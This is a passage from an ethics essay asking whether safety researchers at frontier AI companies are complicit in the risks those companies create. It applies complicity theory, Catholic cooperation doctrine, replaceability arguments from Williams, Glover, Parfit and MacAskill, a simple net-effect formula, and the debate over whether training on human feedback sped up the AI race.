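Catholic moral theologians worked on the same problem centuries earlier. Barrera, who writes on Christian ethics, traces the principle to Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787), who distinguished formal from material cooperation with wrongdoing. A person cooperates formally by sharing the wrongdoer's bad will, which is always a sin, and materially by helping with the bad act without sharing that will, which is sometimes permissible. Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, notes that Liguori took the distinction from a tradition already about a century old.

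The theologians then divided material cooperation into immediate, where the help is essential to carrying out the wrong, and mediate, where it is not. The Catholic Thing's *Cooperation with evil* (2014) illustrates this with abortion, which the Church holds to be gravely wrong. Someone who operates the equipment cooperates immediately, which is not permitted even under duress, while someone who cuts the clinic's grass cooperates only mediately. Rozier (2012) gives another example of mediate cooperation, in which a technician repairs a student's internet connection for schoolwork and the student then uses it to look at pornography. For mediate cooperation to be permissible, he also requires a proportionate reason and no danger of scandal.

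Scandal in this sense means leading someone else into wrongdoing by one's example. It is an early form of the worry that working at a company signals endorsement of it. Even if a researcher's own work is harmless, a student who sees them at the company may conclude that working there is fine and take a job making its models more powerful.

Liguori's distinction and Lepora and Goodin's formula mostly lead to the same judgments, since both depend on what a person wants and how closely they are involved. But under Liguori's distinction, a proportionate reason can excuse only mediate help, meaning help that isn't essential to the wrong, so anyone whose help is essential has to stop, whatever good they hope to do, while Lepora and Goodin set no such limit.

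### Are the companies doing anything wrong?

Critics who say that frontier AI companies are already committing a wrong by risking human extinction must explain how creating a risk can be wrong when no disaster follows.

Suppose a man puts a revolver with ten chambers and one bullet to a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger once. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say the man wronged the stranger, because he had no right to risk the stranger's life. If companies expose everyone to a risk as high as Hubinger's estimate, they do something similar to about 8 billion people. A 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and even a chance of one in 10,000 amounts to 800,000.

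People impose risks on each other all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines endanger people who live under flight paths. If every risk imposed without consent were wrong, driving would be wrong, so the critics need to explain why it is acceptable. The usual explanation is that the risk to each person is small, nearly everyone benefits from being allowed to drive, elected governments set the rules, and the injured or their families can claim compensation. A risk of extinction is far larger and would leave nobody to compensate. If the companies decide for themselves how much of that risk to accept, it also lacks the public authority that speed limits have.

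Defenders can answer that AI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill many of the people it endangers. But a dying patient has far more to gain from the gamble than a healthy child does, and a company cannot take the risk for one without taking it for the other. Defenders can add that sick people have not consented to delay either, which is a serious point if a death from a missing cure counts the same as a death from a dangerous machine. Many people, though, think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them, so they would give more weight to the complaint of those endangered. Neither side can get permission from 8 billion people, and the nearest realistic substitute is a decision by governments that answer to them.

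Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, an engineer who honestly thinks the danger is negligible escapes blame only if they could not have found out more or had no duty to do so.

Even if endangering everyone is wrong, a company might justify doing so as a way to prevent something worse. Gardner discusses a man whose kidnappers tell him to crash a plane into a skyscraper, or they will have 50 larger planes crashed into 50 larger skyscrapers. Gardner suggests that the man would be justified in crashing the one plane. A careful AI company can similarly argue that if it does not build superintelligence, a careless company will.

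This defense works only if the company's entry into the race actually prevents the worse wrong. Suppose a careless company on its own would impose a 20 percent risk, and a careful company that took its place would impose 10 percent. The careful company would then halve the risk. But if the careless company stays in the race and hurries because of its new competitor, the total might rise to 25 percent, and the careful company would have added to the risk it meant to reduce. Karnofsky's plan for Anthropic could have this effect.

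Gardner's condition about reasons also means that a company can appeal to its rivals' recklessness only if it builds AI to prevent the harm they would do. One test is whether it would stop if it could confirm that its rivals had stopped. A company that would carry on for the profits is in the arms dealer's position. Someone who agrees with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that building such AI is "deontologically evil", meaning wrong whatever the results, would probably reject the justification even for a company that passed the test.

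The argument also runs into difficulty when several companies use it at once. Each may be right about what would happen if it alone withdrew, but together they create a danger that none of them could justify. Kutz distinguishes harms that people cause by acting on a shared plan from harms, such as pollution, that many people cause without one. Work inside one company fits the first description, but the race between companies is more like pollution. It is therefore easier to say what a researcher has joined by working for a company than by contributing to the race.

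Even if a company could justify a wrong, researchers who helped commit it might still have something to answer for. On Gardner's view, to justify a wrong is to show that one had sufficient reason to commit it, and it remains a wrong. The researchers would still have to give their own reasons for helping, though the company's reasons might also justify their help.

A narrower charge is that companies are building powerful AI carelessly. That may be wrong even if building it is justified, just as a hospital may be right to attempt a dangerous operation but wrong to skip sterilizing the instruments. Anyone who helps a company build superintelligence may be complicit if the main wrong is building it at all under present conditions. But if the wrong is cutting corners on safety, many safety researchers are working against it.

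### Four jobs compared

None of these philosophers had frontier AI companies in mind, so applying their views takes some interpretation. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the company is wrong to build or release a dangerous model, and all four people know enough to see that this is wrong.

| Job | Kutz | Gardner | Lepora and Goodin | Formal and material cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
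| Pretraining researcher | Accountable for taking part | Complicit if the company uses the work | Perhaps a co-principal, which is worse than complicit | At least immediate material cooperation, so forbidden |
| Alignment researcher whose work ships in products | Accountable if they mean to do their part in building the model | Complicit if the work helps the company do wrong | Complicit, with little or no shared purpose | Usually mediate, so allowed for a proportionate reason |
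| Evaluator who can delay a release | Accountable if they help carry the release out | Complicit if they approve it, and perhaps if they fail to stop it | Heavily to blame if the release depends on their approval | Immediate if their approval is essential |
| Outside auditor paid by the company | Complicit if the report could provide cover | Complicit only if the report actually helps | Complicit if they should have known how the company would use the report | Mediate, but with a danger of scandal |

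A pretraining researcher would find it hardest to deny complicity, but even that case depends on what one considers the wrong to be. Reagle says that consultants who install a biometric database for an oppressive regime are co-principals when the regime tracks innocent people, while a researcher who improves facial recognition only contributes to harm that others do later. A pretraining researcher resembles the consultants if training the model is itself the wrong, but is a more distant contributor if the wrong is a catastrophe that occurs years later, after many other people's decisions. Coxon, who did this kind of work before he resigned, could be a co-principal or a more distant contributor.

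The accounts disagree most about the alignment researcher. Suppose she invents a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably and refuse to help criminals. The company uses it in its next model, which sells better as a result. She may say that she only wanted whatever the company built to be less dangerous and never meant to help build the model. If so, she comes closer to what Kutz calls facilitation, aiding a wrong without intending to promote it. He does not apply the Complicity Principle directly to such cases and discusses them in a separate chapter, *Problematic Accountability*. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend the principle to people who knowingly take part, which would make it harder for her to deny that she is complicit.

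Her claim about her intentions is also open to doubt. Her job is to improve the company's models, her managers plan releases around her work, and she may own shares that rise when a release succeeds. An airman could not say that he intended only to navigate. Her claim is stronger if she chose her project for its effect on the risk, despite commercial pressure, and would be content if the company sold nothing.

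Lepora and Goodin don't need to settle what she intends, because her knowing that she helps is enough to make her complicit. But their formula leaves out the harm she prevents. If her method makes a dangerous release both more likely and less dangerous, the formula counts her contribution to the release as blame. The benefit matters only to the separate question of whether she acted rightly on balance, so a high score does not show that she should have turned down the job.

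The evaluator's complicity depends more on what they do in their position. If they delay a dangerous release, they help to prevent or postpone the wrong, but if they approve a model they believe is too dangerous, they may contribute more centrally than any engineer. Gardner holds that failing to prevent a wrong can also make someone complicit, although people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. An evaluator with the power to delay a release is unusually well placed to prevent a wrong by others. Lepora and Goodin likewise say that a lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer is more to blame than the other swimmers on the beach, because rescue is the lifeguard's job.

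However, the power to delay may be only formal. If executives routinely overrule evaluators, an evaluator's approval is not very central to the release and their objections have little effect. On Kutz's view, an evaluator who objects, is overruled and then helps prepare the release is still complicit, because they intentionally took part in it.

The closest parallel to the outside auditor is Kutz's example of the American government lawyers who wrote memos on interrogation after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The lawyers argued that large groups of detainees had no legal protection against torture. Kutz thinks that officials would probably have carried out many of the abuses even if the lawyers had refused, and some of the abuse may have happened before the lawyers wrote anything. He still considers the lawyers morally tainted, because they gave the officials cover. An auditor who writes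 a reassuring report on a model that the company has already decided to release could give the company the same cover.

The parallel with the lawyers fails for an auditor who honestly tells the public what is wrong with the model. Kutz describes the lawyers' reasoning as poor and strangely certain, and their conclusions suited the people who asked for them. An auditor paid by the company has a motive to write that way but need not do so. Taking the fee does not itself help the company build anything, but as the example of the doctor shows, working only for money is no defence when the work does help. On Gardner's view, one would also need to know whether the report had any effect, such as persuading a regulator to allow the release.

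### Complicit and still right

Lepora and Goodin separate the question of whether someone is complicit from whether they did the right thing. They ask whether the person contributed to a wrong, whether they were responsible for contributing and how much blame they deserve, and then whether contributing was the right thing to do anyway. Their book opens with a soldier in a war-torn country who asked, after a medical talk, whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and was told yes. The advice could spare a victim infection or pregnancy, but it also treated rape as something to be done more safely. A minimal safety measure at a reckless AI company raises the same difficulty, because it makes a wrong less harmful without stopping it.

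Their most detailed case is the refugee camps that formed after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. More than two million people fled the country, including the soldiers and militias who had carried out the genocide. These men became the leaders of the camps, where they diverted food, trained recruits, killed opponents and used civilians as human shields. International aid organizations could reach the refugees only through these leaders. The United Nations refugee agency had them list who should receive food, and hired 300 security staff whom they selected.

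Lepora and Goodin conclude that the aid organizations were complicit in the abuse of the refugees because the organizations knowingly strengthened the people responsible. They still think it was right to bring medical help when cholera struck the camp at Goma, which held 850,000 people. They judge other kinds of help case by case, and say an organization should refuse to help when the harm from its complicity would outweigh the good its help would do. Pure motives do not remove the blame, and an organization that leaves to avoid complicity can abandon people who need help.

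Safety researchers differ from the aid workers in two ways that make it easier for researchers to overestimate the good they are doing. The aid workers treated people who were already dying and could count the patients they saved, whereas a safety researcher hopes to make a future disaster less likely and may never learn whether they succeeded. The aid workers also helped the victims directly and benefited the militias only as a side effect, while a researcher often helps the victims by improving the wrongdoer's product.

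Gardner would consider a person's justification before deciding whether to call them an accomplice, so a researcher with a good enough reason for helping might not be complicit at all. Lepora and Goodin would call the same researcher complicit but say they are acting rightly. Both views can support the same career choice, but a researcher who accepts that they are contributing to a wrong has more reason to keep looking for ways to contribute less, and to be open about what the company is doing, than one who thinks they have nothing to answer for.

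In *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered*, Rubio (2022) moves the older Catholic tradition in that direction. She wants to keep its tolerance for material cooperation but balance it with a moral duty to resist. For a safety researcher, resistance could mean refusing particular tasks, objecting to a release or supporting laws that the employer opposes.

The reason for staying can also stop applying. Cholera justified help that the aid organizations might not have been right to give without the outbreak. A researcher who joins because a company has nobody to monitor its models needs a new justification for staying once the monitoring works and other people can run it.

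## Does it matter that someone else would take the job?

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health rules out many jobs, so his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that the post will otherwise go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research harder.

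Bernard Williams invented George in 1973 to attack utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does most for everyone's well-being. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams complains that a utilitarian would tell George to take the job and would think this obvious. He thinks this answer leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses and the other man speeds up the research, that is the other man's doing. Williams links this idea of responsibility to integrity, meaning a person's loyalty to their own deepest commitments.

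Williams accepted that consequences can decide such cases. In his companion example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that Jim should probably accept, and objected only to treating the answer as obvious.

George would be doing work he thinks should not exist, whereas an alignment researcher would be doing work they believe in for an employer they distrust. George is more like someone who fears superintelligence but takes a pretraining job to keep a more eager engineer out of it. But George and the alignment researcher might both defend themselves by saying that someone else would take the job. That defence fails under Kutz's principle, because a person who intentionally takes part is accountable even if someone else would have taken their place. It is more persuasive to people who judge a choice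 by its results.

### Acts that seem to make no difference

The Oxford philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His example was a scientist who admits that his country should not develop chemical weapons but says that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover saw that almost anyone could use this excuse, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. But he thought it was very hard to refute for anyone who cares mainly about consequences, and he accepted that an act that really changes nothing is not wrong because of its effects.

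Glover first dealt with a similar excuse, that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so when they return and find a hundred beans on every plate, each takes a single bean from each villager. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit leaves believing he has harmed no one, although the villagers have again lost their whole lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm they do together, which he called the principle of divisibility.

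By that principle, if 1,000 engineers together bring a disaster forward by a year, each of them has brought it forward by nearly nine hours. But the principle doesn't resolve the chemist's case, because if one bandit stays at home and a new recruit takes his place, the villagers go just as hungry.

Glover's case against the chemist relied on side effects. Someone who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, whereas the rival applicants probably don't choose their work by its usefulness. Taking the job also makes such work a little more respectable among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion. A rival who failed to get the post would only complain about the shortage of jobs, but a scientist who refuses on principle can affect how others see the work, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover wrote that such acts "help to create a climate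 where social pressures are less". He called it a spiral when each person who acts makes the next more likely to follow, though nobody can say in advance how many refusals it takes to start one.

Glover also considered a scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as possible without getting fired. That scientist would have to deceive people every day, and Glover doubted that anyone could keep the habit out of the rest of their life.

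Glover admitted that side effects are not always a strong enough reason to refuse a job. An obscure scientist with a large family to feed and no other prospects might have no influence worth protecting, and could then have good reason to accept. Well-known safety researchers are in a different position from unknown ones because many people notice whether they join or refuse. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the essay, describes a fairness objection that Glover's method has trouble with. It can be unfair not to do one's part even when nobody else has to do more as a result. This objection might apply to a researcher who takes a well-paid post that others turned down on principle.

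Glover replied to Williams's point about integrity that others often suffer when people keep their own hands clean. He recalled a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. Other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover thought we can admire someone who cannot bring himself to shoot one captive to save nineteen others and still think he chose wrongly. Williams would answer that this reluctance expresses the person's belief that the act is wrong, so it is more than a feeling to weigh against the nineteen lives.

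### Harms that people do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, but if you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place and you can save ten other people on your own. If all five of you go to the platform, you might claim credit for a fifth of the miners, or twenty lives, and think this better than saving ten. Parfit says this is a mistake, because the miners would be saved without you and the ten people die needlessly. To work out how much good an act does, we have to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

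Taking a safety job that an equally good candidate would otherwise take is like taking a place on that platform. Being replaceable therefore gives someone who could do useful work elsewhere a reason to go and do it.

Judging people by the difference they make is more awkward when they cause harm. Two men, X and Y, shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Given what Y did, X made no difference, and the same is true of Y. Yet nobody would say that they did nothing wrong. Parfit's solution was that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. To avoid condemning everybody, he counted only the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and an uninvolved third person had all acted differently, but the third person is not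 in the smallest group because a change by X and Y would have been enough.

Two AI companies that would each build a dangerous system without the other are much like X and Y, so neither can excuse itself by saying that its rival would have built one anyway. It is less clear whether safety researchers are more like Y or Astaire. They seem to fall outside the group if their company would have built and released the same model without them, but they may fall inside it if the company could not sell a model until somebody had trained it to behave. The next applicant is even harder to place, because someone who would have taken the job has not yet done anything, whereas Y fired a shot.

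Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit assumed it is easy to work out each person's responsibility from the total effect of many acts, and to trace causal chains of harm. Both assumptions look doubtful for a company with thousands of employees. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that what makes each act wrong is its causal relation to the harm, rather than mere participation. That would bring Parfit's cases closer to Gardner's account of complicity than to Kutz's.

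Parfit then took back his solution. He had called it a mistake to ignore what people do together, but in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that what each gunman intended and had reason to expect could explain the wrong. If neither knew about the other, each had reason to believe that he was killing someone. If they agreed to shoot together, each did wrong in agreeing, because his agreement made the other's shot more likely. If they had no agreement but each was certain that the other would fire, one must ask why they fired. Members of a firing squad may be following orders or want to spare each other the responsibility for the death. Parfit thought that such motives might or might not deserve blame.

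On this later view, a researcher can rely on the next applicant only if she is nearly sure that there is one. Parfit compared the possible outcomes to heights on a map. Some groups are stuck in a flat valley, where no member can improve things alone but trying doesn't make them worse. Each member should try if there is any chance that enough others will too. Other groups are on a lower peak, where anyone who moves alone makes things worse, but they could all reach a higher peak by moving together. Each member of such a group has to predict what the rest will do. A researcher whose successor would be just as careful is in the flat valley. If the successor would be careless, the researcher may be on the lower peak, where quitting alone does harm but quitting with others might do good.

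### Taking a harmful job in order to do good

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement and 80,000 Hours, made replaceability part of career advice. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2014) describes a graduate, Sophie, who can work as a charity doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or take a job paying $150,000 and give away two thirds of it. If she would save ten lives a week at the charity and the next applicant would save nine, her taking the job saves only one more. Hardly anyone in a lucrative job gives away much, so if she doesn't earn and donate the money, nobody else will do it in her place.

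MacAskill then asks whether it is acceptable for Sophie to take the lucrative job if it is a harmful one, such as engineering for a petrochemical company. If she refuses, another engineer takes the job and the company emits about as much carbon dioxide as it would have with her. People hurt by climate change are no worse off if she takes the job, and some of the world's poorest people gain from her donations. He thinks they would all ask her to take it if they understood the situation.

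Taking a job that someone else would have taken can still change who gets hurt. A trader who speculates in wheat, for example, may harm different poor people than their replacement would have. MacAskill thinks such a job can still be the better choice if the harm is an unintended side effect and is either smaller than the harm the replacement would do or far smaller than the good the worker's donations do. He doesn't defend becoming a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

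MacAskill's real-life examples are Oskar Schindler and Friedrich Engels. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Engels worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Marx's research. MacAskill grants that George may have good reason to refuse, but argues that many people who feel the same revulsion are mistaken about what their commitments require. A climate campaigner who is reluctant to work for an oil company feels that way because she cares about the climate. If taking the job would help the climate more, he argues, integrity requires her to overcome her reluctance.

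A safety researcher is more like Sophie at the charity than Sophie at the petrochemical company, because nearly all the good the researcher does comes from the work itself, and a replacement would do part of that good. MacAskill's argument better fits an engineer at an AI company who gives away most of their pay. Those donations can be large. One Anthropic employee, in a discussion of Carlsmith's decision to join, said the company matched relatively early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their shares.

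A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a research institute for practical ethics, cites an objection from a man named Allen, who says he has more than three decades of experience on Wall Street. He thinks the people who packaged mortgages into securities before the financial crisis could not undo the harm even by giving away everything they had ever made. Allen is adding up what everyone did, while MacAskill asks what changes when one more person joins, so the objection does not refute MacAskill. But according to the post, a donor can also feel wholly responsible for the good and only partly responsible for the harm. Safety researchers make the same error if they take full credit for their own research but treat the race as a responsibility shared by everyone.

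Politicians defend selling weapons to brutal regimes much as Gardner's arms dealer might, by saying that the sale leaves the victims no worse off. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, and argues that it will often fail to justify such sales.

### A simple model

A formula makes it easier to see how these considerations interact:

net effect = S − rqS − (1 − r)A − O

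- S is the good that a person's safety work would do.
- r is the chance that the company would fill the post anyway.
- q is how good the replacement would be on safety, as a fraction of the person's own quality.
- A is the harm of adding one more worker to the company.
- O is the good that the person would do elsewhere.

The term rqS is the safety work the company would probably have got from someone else, so the researcher cannot count it as their own contribution. The harm A counts only to the extent that the job might have stayed empty, because if someone else would have taken it, the company has the same number of workers either way.

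The numbers below are invented, with S = 10, A = 20 and O = 3.

| Chance of a replacement (r) | Replacement's quality (q) | Safety work added | Harm added | Good given up | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 3 | −5.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −4 |

A person's replaceability, r, reduces the good they do as well as the harm. When r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the harm falls from 10 to 2, and the safety work they add falls from 7.5 to 5.5. People who excuse the harm by saying "someone else would do it" but count all of their own research as a benefit are using two different values of r.

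With these numbers, a higher r strengthens the case for taking the job, because the harm of an extra worker (A = 20) is greater than the good the replacement would do (5). If A were only 4, a higher r would weaken the case. So someone considering the job should hope to be easy to replace if they think working at the company does great harm, and hard to replace if they think it does little.

If the company is certain to find someone equally good, then r and q are both 1 and the net effect is −O. The person does no harm and no good by taking the job, and gives up whatever they would have done elsewhere.

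For a pretraining researcher who does no safety work, S is zero, so the net effect is −(1 − r)A − O, which cannot be positive. "Someone else would do it" can at most show that the researcher adds no harm. To justify taking the job, they need some other benefit, such as Sophie's donations.

The formula leaves out what the replacement would otherwise have done. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect. A person who takes a job displaces another candidate, who takes a different job and displaces someone there, and so on. Suppose the candidate whom a safety researcher displaces does outside safety work worth 2 units. With r at 0.9, this adds 1.8 to the net effect. If the candidate instead joins a rival's pretraining team, the net effect falls. O needs a similar adjustment, since somebody else might do part of the work that the researcher gives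 up.

The formula also leaves out the influence on colleagues that Glover described, and any trust the company gains from the researcher's presence. It does not measure responsibility either, so a positive result would not satisfy Williams, who thinks it matters which person does the harm.

Nobody knows r or q very well. 80,000 Hours, which had promoted the idea of replaceability, wrote in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) that using the idea to show that a job has little impact requires a much more detailed analysis, like the one 80,000 Hours had done for doctors. It suggested asking potential employers what they would do if they could not hire you. It also warned that people who suit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. This is a problem for the defence, because the safety researchers with the most to offer can be least confident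 that the company would do as well without them.

### "Stop boycotting alignment roles!"

The argument came up again in autumn 2026, during the dispute over prosaic alignment, meaning work on making today's kinds of model behave well. Critics say the techniques will not work on superintelligence but do let companies release models sooner. Supporters say the work teaches researchers things they will need later. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026), published on November 24, addressed people who were refusing or leaving alignment jobs because they thought the work did more harm than good.

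Halberstadt calls this a great debate for an independent researcher choosing a project, but irrelevant to whether someone should take an alignment job at a frontier AI company. He argues that plenty of talented engineers want to work there, so if you refuse, the company will hire somebody just as good who "won't care about existential risk", and it will not slow down at all.

Halberstadt argues that taking the job can matter even if the replacement is just as able, because the two people would choose different problems. Someone who doesn't worry about extinction would work on whatever helps release the current model, while someone who does could choose research that might still help with far more capable systems. So q in the formula can be well below 1 even when both people are equally talented.

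This is also why he can set the larger debate aside. When the company is sure to fill the post, the difference between the two people's work is what matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all prosaic alignment does harm, but the worried researcher's work would do 2 units of harm and the replacement's would do 5. The world is then 3 units better off if the worried researcher takes the job, before counting what that person could have done elsewhere.

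A commenter called RationalElf used the same argument to defend working elsewhere. If someone equally good would take the job, a person who cares about extinction can do something else without weakening the company's alignment team. RationalElf thought that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Encode, an advocacy group, probably reduce the risk more per person than most companies' alignment teams do. Both are short of talent, and probably only people who care about extinction would take their jobs. Halberstadt largely agreed. He was writing for people who would otherwise not do safety work, and gave himself as an example, since his alternative is an ordinary software job. For such people, O is close to zero. The case for his advice is much weaker for an established safety researcher who could work at METR.

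RationalElf also doubted the premise, believing that companies sometimes leave alignment posts empty or fill them with noticeably weaker candidates. Part of the commenter's reason was that many people they knew in such jobs were unreliable or had long unproductive spells. Halberstadt replied that this matters only to an applicant who has reason to think they would be much better than the alternative, which he considered unlikely given how well these companies pay. If RationalElf is right about empty posts, a new researcher's safety work would count for more, but so would the harm of giving the company an extra worker.

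Halberstadt admits he has no clean answer to why his reasoning would not also recommend capabilities work. He thinks frontier research is obviously bad while prosaic alignment is close to the line, and that this is enough to separate them. The formula suggests a better reason, which is that a worried person in an alignment job can redirect the work toward safety, while the same person in pretraining can add little good unless they work badly on purpose.

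He also recommends staying ready to resign, preferably together with colleagues, because the employer and the public will notice a resignation more than they notice someone who never joined. This is in tension with his claim that companies can replace anyone. A company with equally able applicants waiting can easily replace one researcher's labour, so a resignation would have to work by embarrassing the company or by many people leaving at once. He also advises people to announce their red lines before they start, so that friends can hold them to account. MacAskill had suggested much the same to philanthropists who feared that rich colleagues would corrupt them.

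### Good work at a harmful institution

Halberstadt's advice depends on the idea that it can be acceptable to work for an organization whose overall effect is bad. Carlsmith had defended this idea when he announced his move to Anthropic in November 2025. He tentatively thought that Anthropic does more good than harm, and he felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without the company. But he noted that one must also consider what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which is Todd's point applied to the whole company. He was less sure of Anthropic's overall effect than he wanted to be, but he did not think his choice depended on it.

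As a first approximation, Carlsmith expects a new employee to strengthen whatever an institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm. But this can be wrong for a particular person whose work pushes in another direction. He would examine each case separately, allowing for bias, uncertainty and the old rules of thumb against working at harmful institutions. He knows people working on safety at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he believes they are doing good and are right to be there.

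That is an intuition about people he knows, and he says he is not trying to settle the whole question. It also relies on researchers to estimate their own effect, which is the hardest thing to estimate and the one they have most reason to get wrong. Nearly everyone who joins a harmful institution with good intentions thinks their own work counteracts the harm. Some of them must be right, since some people do restrain the institutions they work for, but we can't tell which ones from their sincerity.

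Carlsmith adds that some theories of decision-making complicate the question, because they tell a person to take into account that their choice is correlated with other people's, even if no one's choice causes anyone else's. Two researchers with the same training and the same worries will probably reach the same conclusion about the same job offer. On these theories, each should judge accepting as a policy, by asking what would happen if everyone who reasons this way accepted. A related idea is to follow the policy one would have chosen before knowing one's own position.

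For companies, this reasoning seems to favour stopping, because every racer would be better off if all of them held back. But Carlsmith and Karnofsky both expect some competitors to race whatever anyone else does. Carlsmith replies that these competitors' choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't assume that they would hold back if it did.

The reply works less well for individual researchers. Executives who would never stop may be beyond influence, but safety researchers' choices about jobs resemble those of other safety researchers, many of whom know each other and have read the same arguments. If they all refused, a company could no longer count on finding a replacement, because the next candidate might refuse for the same reasons.

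Suppose that 100 researchers are each in the situation described in the first row of the table, with a 90 percent chance that the company would fill the post if they refused. For each researcher deciding alone, taking the job does slightly more good than harm, at +0.5. But if all 100 refused, the company might run short of candidates, and the chance of filling each post might drop to 50 percent. Judged as a policy for the whole group, taking the jobs then scores −5.5 per person, or −550 in total.

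Taking the jobs could also be the better policy. Shlegeris argued that the first few safety people at a company do the most valuable work, so losing all 100 could do far more than 100 times the harm of losing one. If their safety work were worth an average of 20 units each instead of 10, taking the jobs would score +2 per person, even if only half the posts were refilled.

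## Does safety work inside a company speed up the race?

The calculation for those 100 researchers counted every extra worker at an AI company as a harm, even one hired to make AI safer. Critics who count this way think alignment work makes a model reliable and obedient enough to sell, because few customers will pay for one that ignores instructions or insults them. The sales help pay for a more capable model. These critics also think alignment work fixes faults the public would have noticed, so people have less reason to demand a halt.

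One of these critics, Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute, compared practical alignment work to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He argued that if bombs exploded at random, nobody would build them, and there would be no nuclear threat. He concluded that practical alignment work is "accelerationist".

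Nielsen (2025) goes further in *ASI existential risk*. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, for instance to engineer pathogens, so a system that did exactly what its users wanted could still lead to catastrophe. He describes alignment as a kind of safety that the market supplies, and thinks it speeds up both commercial and military development.

If market demand would produce alignment work anyway, though, most alignment researchers are easy to replace and don't much change how fast or how safely AI develops. The charge of complicity is more serious for people who gave a company something it would otherwise have got later.

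### Training on human preferences

Critics who say safety work speeds up the race most often blame the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people see pairs of answers from a language model and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like. They then adjust the language model, over many rounds, so that its answers score higher with the second model.

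Paul Christiano worked on training AI with human judgments at OpenAI from 2017, and he defended the method in early 2023, soon after the company released ChatGPT. He wrote that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they took little interest in the deeper problems with doing so. He wanted a working version so that people could study its failures and build better methods on it.

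Christiano thought the research had sped up AI only slightly. He argued that companies could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers, and that somebody was bound to develop the method as it became more valuable. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public turns against them.

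One critic replied that ChatGPT differed from the older GPT-3 mainly in this training, and that its success had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic added that no other company focused on capabilities had set up the method for itself, but excluded Anthropic from this claim because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

The critic also remembered people who worked on the method saying that it might well not be developed without them, and objected that they could not then call themselves replaceable when its commercial effects came up. Christiano answered that he had always expected someone to develop the method, and that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner or differently. His answer is consistent, but it means he must count the earlier arrival of the harms as well as that of the benefits.

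Comparing OpenAI's models gives a rough idea of how much reinforcement learning improved them. Shortly before ChatGPT, the company released two successive versions of its language model, the first trained to imitate highly rated answers and the second with reinforcement learning. Christiano judged the difference real but modest, and credited ChatGPT's success mainly to a free chat window that anyone could use. A commenter who had run small Turing tests found the first version unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. The models may also have differed in their training data, so neither observation shows how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

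Christiano's and the critic's estimates of the effect were closer than their tone suggested. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion in extra AI investment, or 2 to 5 percent of a yearly total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. He guessed that his own work between 2017 and 2020 had brought it forward by a few days. The critic thought the new money would speed up AI progress three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far worse.

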